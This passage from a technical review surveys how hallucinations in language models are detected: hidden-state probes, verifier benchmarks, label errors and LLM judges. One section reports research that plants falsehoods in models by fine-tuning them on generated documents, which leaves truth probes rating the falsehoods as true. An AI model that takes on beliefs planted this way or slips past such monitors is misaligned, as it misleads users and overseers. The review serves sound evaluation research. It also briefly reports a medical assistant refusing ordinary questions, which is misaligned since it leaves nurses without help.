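BCE is the cross-entropy loss, y is 1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise, and s runs over the entities. The first sum covers every token. Tokens inside an entity take that entity's label, and the rest get the label 0. Because tokens outside entities are so common, those inside count ten times as much (aᵢ = 10 instead of 1). The second sum uses only the highest score in each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, gradually shifting weight from the first sum to the second.

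The paper's example of the phrase "born in 2002" shows why both parts are useful. Say only the last two digits are wrong, and the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum is 6.3, almost all of it a penalty for low scores on tokens without errors. The second is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. The first sum gives the probe a lot to learn from early in training, and the second later lets it concentrate on the token with the error. If the entity is correct, the second sum pushes down the highest score, so every token has to score low.

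A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. These can make the activations more informative, but they also change what the model writes. With a penalty on such changes, the adapted Llama 3.1 8B still had an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers, and its output hardly changed.

The main experiments used about 25,000 training samples drawn from five models. These are the AUROCs for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B:

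| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (worked solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no questions from HealthBench or MATH. The probes' lead is largest on long answers, where a model has many ways to continue a sentence, so its uncertainty is a weaker sign of factual error. On short answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92). The TriviaQA figures overstate how well every method would do on real questions, because the test kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or never, and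 many real questions fall in between.

Asking a model about its own answer was a poor substitute for reading its internal activity. Obeso and colleagues asked models, in a follow-up question, whether a given sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task helped very little.

The same system produced the labels for training and testing, so a probe might score well by reproducing that system's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the answers, and the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. This suggests that the probes had not simply learned one labeller's mistakes, although the two labellers, both Claude models, may make some of the same ones.

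On short answers, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. Probes trained on short answers did worse on long ones, with a gap of about 0.10, so cheap labels for trivia questions cannot replace labels for long text. The probes also worked on text by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04, but this requires running the text through a second model. They did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models write correct statements that smaller models haven't learned, so probes on the smaller models cannot identify them as true.

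The result on MATH could mean that the probes detect mistakes in general, but solution length could also explain part of it. A solution's score is its highest token score, so longer solutions have more chances to get a high one, and harder problems may need longer solutions. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because perplexity had the same advantage and reached only 0.78.

A method built around entities has trouble with false relationships between real entities. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy and a real year, but the claim may be false for the person described. The labeller sometimes marked the whole phrase to handle this, but such cases were a minority.

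Researchers disagree about whether a linear probe is enough. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that it is, because fabrications differ from correct answers mainly by a shift in one direction. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that small neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on the dataset used for training, and by varying amounts in five of six tests on other datasets. Using annotations from Obeso and colleagues, Liang and Wang (2025) report in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* that a neural network raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B, but that recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their table gives accuracies identical to the AUROCs to four decimal places, which is probably a mistake.

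### INTRA and the middle layers

INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), a method by Vazhentsev and colleagues, estimates whether a finished atomic claim is true by combining the claim's hidden states. It does not use the original question or the rest of the answer.

The first step reduces the hidden states of all the claim's tokens to one list of numbers per layer. If h(l, i) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, the summary for that layer is a weighted average:

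h(l) = Σᵢ α(l, i) h(l, i), where α(l, i) = exp(θ·h(l, i)) / Σₖ exp(θ·h(l, k))

During training, the classifier learns θ, a list of numbers that determines which tokens count most. If θ·h is 2 for a date and 0 for each of two other tokens, the date gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each.

A linear classifier then gives each layer's estimate that the claim is true:

p(l) = σ(W·h(l))

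Finally, INTRA combines the estimates from a set L of middle layers:

INTRA = Σ β(l) q(p(l)) + b, summed over the layers l in L

The function q is quantile normalisation, which puts the layers' scores on a common scale. Without it, a score of 0.7 would count the same from a layer that often gives 0.7 as from one that rarely does. The weights β(l) determine how much each layer contributes. One part of the training data is used to fit θ and W, and another to fit β(l) and b.

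For Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA uses layers 11 to 22 of 32, which gave an average AUROC of 0.78. Layer 16 alone gave 0.74, layers 0 to 8 gave 0.65, and layers 24 to 32 gave 0.68. Obeso and colleagues got good results close to the last layer, so the best layers to use probably depend on the task.

### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods using three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Their nine datasets include claims about obscure subjects, claims taken from long answers, real claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, and simple statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". They trained nearly all the probes on PopQA alone, so the other eight datasets show how well each method transfers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models, with the second column calculated from the paper's results for each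 dataset:

| Method | All nine datasets | Without PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| SAPLMA | 0.680 | 0.658 |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| Asking the model, from memory | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| Asking the model, with web search | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, from memory | 0.840 | 0.839 |

INTRA has the highest average of any method that uses only the small models and no search. Its lead over asking the model comes from PopQA, and asking did slightly better on the eight datasets INTRA was not trained on. SAPLMA scored lower than the raw probability of the claim's wording, which needs no training.

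The paper says that INTRA matches asking the model with web search, but this is true only for Llama 3.1 8B, where both have an AUROC of 0.777. Even there, the tie depends on PopQA, where INTRA scores 0.893 and search scores 0.728. On the other eight datasets, search leads by 0.783 to 0.762. Search also leads on Ministral (0.782 to 0.728) and Phi-4-mini (0.765 to 0.695). Two older, simpler probes also beat INTRA on Phi-4-mini, with 0.733 and 0.731. The search version was not especially strong, since it gave a small model five search snippets per claim. INTRA's clearest advantage is speed, at about 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking the model and 950 for asking it with search.

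The results on rare facts were fairly good. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of their subjects. INTRA did best in every group, while the method based on the probability of the wording failed on the rarest subjects. On claims about obscure subjects from long answers, using Llama, INTRA scored 0.735, compared with 0.738 for asking the model and 0.710 for search. The false claims in these tests are mostly a language model's own wrong answers, so a probe can do well by detecting guesses, even without information about the right answers.

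In other languages the probe did little better than chance. On X-Fact, which covers 25 languages, INTRA's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.59 for the three models, while search reached 0.73 for all of them. The best method without search varied by language. For example, INTRA led for Georgian with 0.64 and perplexity led for Tamil with 0.69. Asking the model led to a refusal or something similar for up to 58% of requests in languages other than English.

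### Falsity, uncertainty or familiarity?

A successful probe could be detecting that a claim is false, that the model is uncertain, or that the model knows little about the subject. These conditions usually occur together. Models tend to be right and confident about famous people and to guess about obscure ones, so an ordinary test cannot show which of the three the probe is detecting.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers into two kinds. Some have little to do with the person in question, as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland. Others draw on a real and strong association that is wrong for the question, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it associates him with that city.

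To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Of the 8,787 errors by Llama 3 8B, 16% were associated. They then tested how well several signals could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

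| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the best probe, even though they don't measure whether an answer is right. This is strong evidence that much of what probes detect is familiarity. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. The hidden states of associated errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

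Familiarity and uncertainty can't fully explain the probe's results, though. On associated errors, the probe still reached 0.69, while page views and answer probability were no better than chance. The probe could be detecting a weak signal of falsity, or of how well a particular answer fits a particular question. Each probe was trained on only 2,000 examples, so a larger training set might strengthen that signal. Associated errors are also more common on popular topics. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% about the least popular, while unassociated errors rose from 34% to 94%.

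The experiments by Obeso and colleagues do not settle the question either. Their probes beat measures of uncertainty by a wide margin on long answers, but a probe could do this by measuring only uncertainty about facts, whereas perplexity also reflects uncertainty about wording. Obeso and colleagues also pooled entities from many answers, so a probe could improve its results by giving higher scores to every entity in an answer about an obscure subject.

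Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove misleading cues through the design of the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to decide whether that word was appropriate:

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

All four cases are equally common, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own. Bhandari and colleagues say this rules out shortcuts such as the length of the answer, but a neural network can combine the answer's length with the added word. If wrong answers tend to be longer, it can learn that "False" is appropriate after a long answer and "True" is not, without any information about the facts. Familiarity with the subject could serve as a shortcut in the same way.

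The design seems to help with transfer. Probes built this way and trained on TriviaQA reached AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other datasets and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. On HaluEval questions with Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.74, compared with 0.65 for ordinary probes. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

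### Falsehoods that the model has learned as facts

If a model's training text repeatedly states a falsehood, the model learns it the same way it learns a true statement. It later recalls the falsehood with high confidence, so a probe that relies on recall or uncertainty is likely to miss it. A probe for truth itself would also miss it if the model represents the claim as true. Semantic entropy would not detect it either, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

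In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately teaching models falsehoods. For each falsehood, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these along with ordinary web text. One falsehood was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a move to another tour, to an inverse cube law of gravity.

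They then trained a standard truth probe on 200 unrelated true and false statements and applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted falsehood and one with the truth. For most kinds of falsehood, the probe usually rated the falsehood as true and the truth as false. The main exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as the one about gravity. Training a model on a falsehood can therefore make a probe flag the correct claim as well as miss the false one.

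A system prompt with arguments for the falsehood also often misled the probe, even without any training. Models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, so the probe's score did not reflect a stable belief. A false document in a user's prompt might mislead a probe in the same way.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to build a probe that could catch the implanted falsehoods. They taught Llama 3.1 8B 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 ordinary facts, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Even the successful detections may not show that the model represented those claims as false. The probes may, for example, have picked up traces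 of the generated documents' style, which included unusually many words expressing surprise. Training such a probe also requires a list of falsehoods that the model has learned, which a developer checking ordinary output would not have.

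## How accurately do verifiers detect fabricated claims?

The usual test for verifiers that read evidence is LLM-AggreFact, which MiniCheck's developers built. They have since added RAGTruth, and the test set now has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. The claims include sentences from news and meeting summaries, parts of long answers to questions, Wikipedia sentences, and steps in models' reasoning. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the benchmark covers only faithfulness to the supplied evidence.

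The leaderboard averages the balanced accuracies from its eleven datasets. Each dataset counts equally, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia sentences with the sources they cite, has 358.

| System | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Several models combined | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
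| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Undisclosed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Undisclosed | 78.5% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 75.9% |

The first six rows come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) and the others from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. The top score has risen by only about two points since 2024, when MiniCheck-7B led. The five systems below GauntletScore are "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. They choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text.

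The order of the top five systems means little, because GauntletScore's 95% interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the scores of the next four. Hobbs and Hinson also founded the company that sells GauntletScore, although they finalized the system before running the test and published its verdict on every claim. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on the benchmark's development set, which gave it an advantage because that set comes from the same datasets as the test.

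Scores differ far more between datasets than between systems. The leading systems score about 90% on REVEAL, a dataset of reasoning steps, but about 60% on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions.

When few claims are unsupported, a verifier with good balanced accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore catches 90.8% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15.1% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. But only 8% of RAGTruth's claims are unsupported, so these rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 wrong ones, a precision of 34%. On FactCheck-GPT, where 76% of claims are unsupported, GauntletScore has a precision of 91% despite a lower balanced accuracy of 80.9%.

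### Similar scores, different errors

Balanced accuracy gives a lenient verifier and a strict one the same score if their errors balance out. GauntletScore combines the answers of three commercial models, which Hobbs and Hinson call Readers A, B and C. The first two are decision models, and the third is a general-purpose frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Hobbs and Hinson compared them on 2,992 of the test claims:

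| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and C differ by less than a point in balanced accuracy, but Reader A misses about a third of unsupported claims and Reader C misses about a fifth. However, Reader C wrongly flags twice as many supported claims as Reader A.

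*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern when comparing Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%. The paper's counts imply that Astra wrongly flagged 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

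### Errors in the labels

A verifier can also lose points for a correct judgment if the benchmark's label is wrong. Seo and colleagues examined this with 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks: the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer and CoverBench. They first used a language model to remove claims that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which leaves "this" unexplained. This step discarded about 42% of the original pool. They also removed claims that were nearly copied from their documents, because these were too easy.

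Seo and colleagues then searched for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Three model judges checked whether the dissenting explanations were complete, coherent and sound. The 344 examples that passed all three checks went to human annotators.
3. Two of the paper's authors examined each example, which took about four minutes on average, and then reviewed many of the cases where their answers differed.

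The annotators found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 they checked, the label was right and the model was wrong. So when a model disagreed with a label and gave plausible reasons, it was clearly at fault only about 20% of the time. Before the review, the annotators gave the same assessment in only 52.4% of cases.

They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

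| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document says 1,000.3 and the claim says 1,000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

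Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to produce ClearFacts, which has 1,590 examples. The ambiguous ones form a separate set, GrayFacts. They warn that the 16% of examples with problems is not an estimate for the original benchmarks, because they had filtered the pool and balanced its labels first. They also did not examine examples where all four models agreed with the label, so any mistakes the models shared with the labels remain.

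Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the counts before and after cleaning imply that at least 14 of the 47 "unsupported" labels were wrong. Such errors make a verifier's recall look too low, because it is marked wrong for passing a supported claim. They also matter for GauntletScore's best result, a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN, where no other system on the leaderboard exceeded 70.1%. The test set has only 57 claims from this dataset labeled unsupported, of which GauntletScore flagged 33 and Reader A 21. If 30% of those labels were wrong, a perfect verifier would flag only about 40 of the 57.

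Labeling errors probably explain much of the difficulty of ExpertQA too. With the original labels, Reader C scored 60.3%, no better than the decision models, although it is more capable. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, on which GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had a macro F1 of about 80 for ExpertQA. The measures and models differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

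### How cleaning changed the rankings

Seo and colleagues compared nine verifiers before and after the cleaning. These are the macro F1 scores for four of them, using the original labels for GrayFacts:

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
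| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck appeared slightly better than o1 before the benchmark was cleaned and clearly worse afterwards. The verifiers had not changed, so the benchmark's faults had hidden o1's advantage.

The GrayFacts scores are far below the 50 or so expected from guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the original benchmarks treat ambiguous claims differently, but the selection method probably matters more. An example could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four screening models had disagreed with its label, so any model that judges claims similarly will do badly there. The same method may favour such models on ClearFacts, since it removed ambiguous examples where the screening models disagreed with the label but kept those where they agreed. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking for this reason.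 However, o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may judge some claims the same way.

### General language models as judges

General models usually score much higher as verifiers when the prompt includes worked examples. Seo and colleagues first gave their models only an instruction, then added nine worked examples, which improved all but one of the models. The score for o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study, and the score for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, likewise reports that human-annotated examples of hallucinations make a model substantially better at finding them. Examples probably help because they show how a benchmark labels cases that a short instruction doesn't settle. Many comparisons in which a small specialised verifier beats a large general model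 don't give the general model any examples.

Reasoning can help even more. On the tasks Si and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average macro F1 of 76.8 when it answered immediately and 84.4 when it reasoned first. On summaries of media interviews, the gain was 18 points. Do Rosario and Atef gained only 0.3 points by raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort, but this was a weak test of reasoning because they told the model not to reason in its output, and it used a median of only 21 hidden reasoning tokens even at the higher setting.

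Small verifiers can still compete on ordinary claims. FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter verifier that Si and colleagues trained to explain its verdicts, had a higher average than GPT-5.2 and o3. The gap is larger for claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck-7B with o1, which had the worked examples:

| Source of the claims | MiniCheck-7B | o1 with examples | Gap |
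|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 | 3.4 |
| SciFact | 89.8 | 93.2 | 3.4 |
| HoVer (facts from several articles) | 74.9 | 85.3 | 10.4 |
| CoverBench (tables and other complex formats) | 59.3 | 75.1 | 15.8 |

Both models did worse on CoverBench than on SciFact because the CoverBench claims are harder. The gap between the models was also wider on CoverBench, which reflects a difference between the verifiers. The scores for o1 do not average to its overall 88.7, so they are better for comparing the two models than for judging either one's overall accuracy.

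### How much the instruction matters

The criterion a judge applies can matter more than its ability. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with 300 questions from three datasets. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers.

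Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if labels were assigned at random at each rater's usual rates. If two raters agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people in the study had a κ of 0.81.

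Seven language models then judged the answers, with the short reference answer as a guide. One prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference. Another asked about factual correctness and explained that missing from the reference does not mean false. The table averages κ over the three generators and adds up the errors:

| Judge | κ, faithfulness prompt | κ, correctness prompt | Good answers wrongly flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
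|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the good answers. It flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 answers. With the other prompt, it did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7, and the difference between their κ values shrank from 0.53 to 0.02. Nearly all of the original difference therefore came from how the two models interpreted the faithfulness prompt, rather than from GPT-5.4 being a weak judge. GPT-5.4 applied that prompt strictly, while Claude mostly accepted true additions.

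The second prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a terse correctness prompt for GPT-5-mini. They found that the criterion made a detectable difference but the structure did not. In a separate test, when they removed the additional details from answers before judging them with the faithfulness prompt, the false positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

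A better prompt could not make up for a weak judge. Llama 3 8B passed a simple test of the correctness rule, but on real answers it went from flagging too much to missing 65% of hallucinations. When the criterion is clear, differences between judges better reflect their ability.

The generator also affected the results. On the same questions, GPT-5.4 with the correctness prompt had a κ of 0.78 for Llama's answers and 0.77 for Gemma's, but only 0.62 for Mistral's. Mistral's answers were longer, which gives a judge more details to check and more true additions to mistake for errors.

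### An audit of a medical assistant

MAM-AI is an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone or tablet. It answers medical questions from 87 guideline documents. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested whether the sources supported its answers, using benchmark questions because a planned field trial did not take place.

Ren gave three language models the best guideline passages for 2,989 questions and tested each model with three prompts. Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter model built to detect hallucinations, checked every answer. GPT-5 then sorted the answers Lynx flagged by cause. Only contradictions of the passages and unsupported additions counted as genuine failures, not omissions or refusals.

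| Model and prompt | Genuine failures | Omissions | Refusals | Precision implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original prompt | 79 | 63 | 27 | 47% |
| Gemma 4, final prompt | 99 | 26 | 7 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n, final prompt | 193 | 30 | 103 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5, final prompt | 111 | 8 | 0 | 93% |

Over all nine combinations, about a third of the flags were for omissions or refusals. Lynx did worst on Gemma 4 with the original prompt, which often led the model to advise seeing a doctor instead of answering. Lynx's precision rose with the final prompt, which made the model more helpful, so precision depended partly on how often the generator refused to answer. The paper gives Lynx's precision as 36% to 57%, which does not match most of these counts. The counts leave out a small group of unclear cases, but those are unlikely to explain the difference.

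There is only weak evidence for Ren's claim that Lynx has high recall. GPT-5 also reread 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination and found many more failures. If that sample is representative, 23.1% of Gemma 4's answers with the final prompt contained a genuine failure. Lynx found failures in only 3.3%, so it would have missed about six out of seven.

For Qwen3.5 with the most detailed prompt, the two methods gave failure rates of 1% and 96%. Ren considers the larger estimate unreliable because GPT-5 counted sound medical details as failures when the three supplied passages did not mention them. But the study's definition counts such details as unsupported additions, so Lynx's recall depends on whether one accepts that definition. No clinician labelled these answers, so the audit cannot settle the question.

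Another part of Ren's study did use doctors' judgments. Physicians had decided whether answers to medical questions met specific criteria, such as giving a particular piece of advice, and five language models judged the same cases. This is a broader task than finding fabrications, but it reveals a similar problem:

| Judge | Overall agreement with physicians | Agreement when criterion met | Agreement when criterion not met |
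|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 was the best of the five models at detecting failures, although it had the lowest overall agreement. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but missed more than half of the failures. Many people would prefer GPT-5 for checking medical advice despite its lower agreement. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b to score these criteria because it was more balanced. However, gpt-oss-120b failed the checks for the hallucination audit because it treated omissions and refusals as hallucinations, as Lynx did.

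### Specialist fields, languages and subtle errors

Judges also tend to be lenient in other fields. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but were poor at detecting incorrect feedback.

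Political claims are harder still. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. From memory alone, the models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The scores are low partly because PolitiFact has six ratings, so a model has to distinguish, for example, "half true" from "mostly true". Models with reasoning and web search still did not perform well, but carefully selected evidence helped considerably.

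At the other extreme, Monperrus (2026) tested language models on the author's own biography. The best judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93. The labels should be unusually reliable because the subject of a biography knows the right answers. The claims also concern plain facts about one life.

Small verifiers are poor at checking calculations. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into documents, each with one correct and one incorrect claim about the answer. MiniCheck-7B scored 51.3% and ThinknCheck 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Training a version of ThinknCheck on some arithmetic and scientific claims raised its score to only 61.0%. A verifier that does well on LLM-AggreFact can therefore be little better than guessing at checking a total in a financial report.

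Most of these tests are in English. The search method that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested scored 0.73 on multilingual claims and 0.98 on simple statements about cities. Language may explain some of the gap, but the multilingual claims were also real disputed ones, which are harder to check. Isolating the effect of language would require testing the same claims in each language.

Subtle errors in long documents are easy to miss. In AggreFact-CNN, a summary of several sentences may be right except for a single time, quantity or name. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 of these summaries that Reader A got wrong, and eight of those correct judgments depended on checking one sentence at a time. AI agents classified these cases without human review, so the count is only a rough guide. Reader A's balanced accuracy was lower on longer documents, at 74.7% for those of at least 800 words compared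 with 80.2% for those under 200, although the mix of datasets also differs between these groups.

There is little evidence on how accurately verifiers check text from the newest models. The papers behind LLM-AggreFact's datasets appeared in 2023 and 2024, so the benchmark contains no text from later models. Ren's audit used newer generators but had no human labels for faithfulness. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, their remaining errors could be harder to catch, and scores on older text would then overstate how well verifiers work on newer text.

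### Why one accuracy figure does not carry over

Tests of the same verifier can give very different results. On SciFact, Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, while Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 89.8. A verifier that gives every claim the same verdict gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0%, which suggests a fault in how Rao and colleagues ran the model or read its output. A version of ThinknCheck without reasoning scored 21.7% in the same test, far worse than guessing, which also points to a technical problem. Seo and colleagues' filtering and cleaning may account for some of the gap. The choice of measure cannot explain it, because the two measures nearly coincide when the classes are about equal in size, as they were in Seo and colleagues' sample.

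The same version of Jev scored 78.7% on the leaderboard and 73.3% in the test by Do Rosario and Atef. Their use of the development set is unlikely to explain the difference, because GauntletScore did about equally well on new claims from that set (79.3%) and on the test set (79.5%). The wording of the question may have made Jev stricter or more lenient. Their sample was also small. It had only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, and misjudging one of them lowers the average over all eleven datasets by more than a point. When Do Rosario and Atef pooled all the claims instead of averaging the datasets' scores, the same verdicts gave Jev 79.3%.

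Even where a verifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same in a new setting, its precision changes with the share of claims that are bad. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a test of small language models, found that hallucination rates varied 37-fold between subject areas. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard. With GauntletScore's average recall of 77.2% and false positive rate of 18.1%, precision would be 50% at a hallucination rate of 19.2% and 23% at 6.5%. Vectara's figures are for whole summaries. If a summary with a hallucination makes many claims and only one is bad, the share of bad claims is smaller, so precision for individual claims is lower.

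Anyone using a verifier in a new setting therefore has to test it there, on labelled output from the generator it will check. Valjakka and colleagues recommend a small human-labelled set for checking automatic labels, but estimating recall can take more labelling when errors are rare. With 200 unsupported claims and a recall of about 80%, the margin of error is still 5 or 6 percentage points. If 8% of claims are unsupported, as in RAGTruth, finding 200 of them by random sampling means labelling about 2,500 claims. At the speed MiniCheck's developers labelled claims, this would take one person about 70 hours.

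## What happens to a flagged claim, and does revising it help?

A flag does nothing for the reader until the system acts on it. The system can block the answer or attach a warning, as HaluGate does, but a check-and-revise loop changes the text itself:

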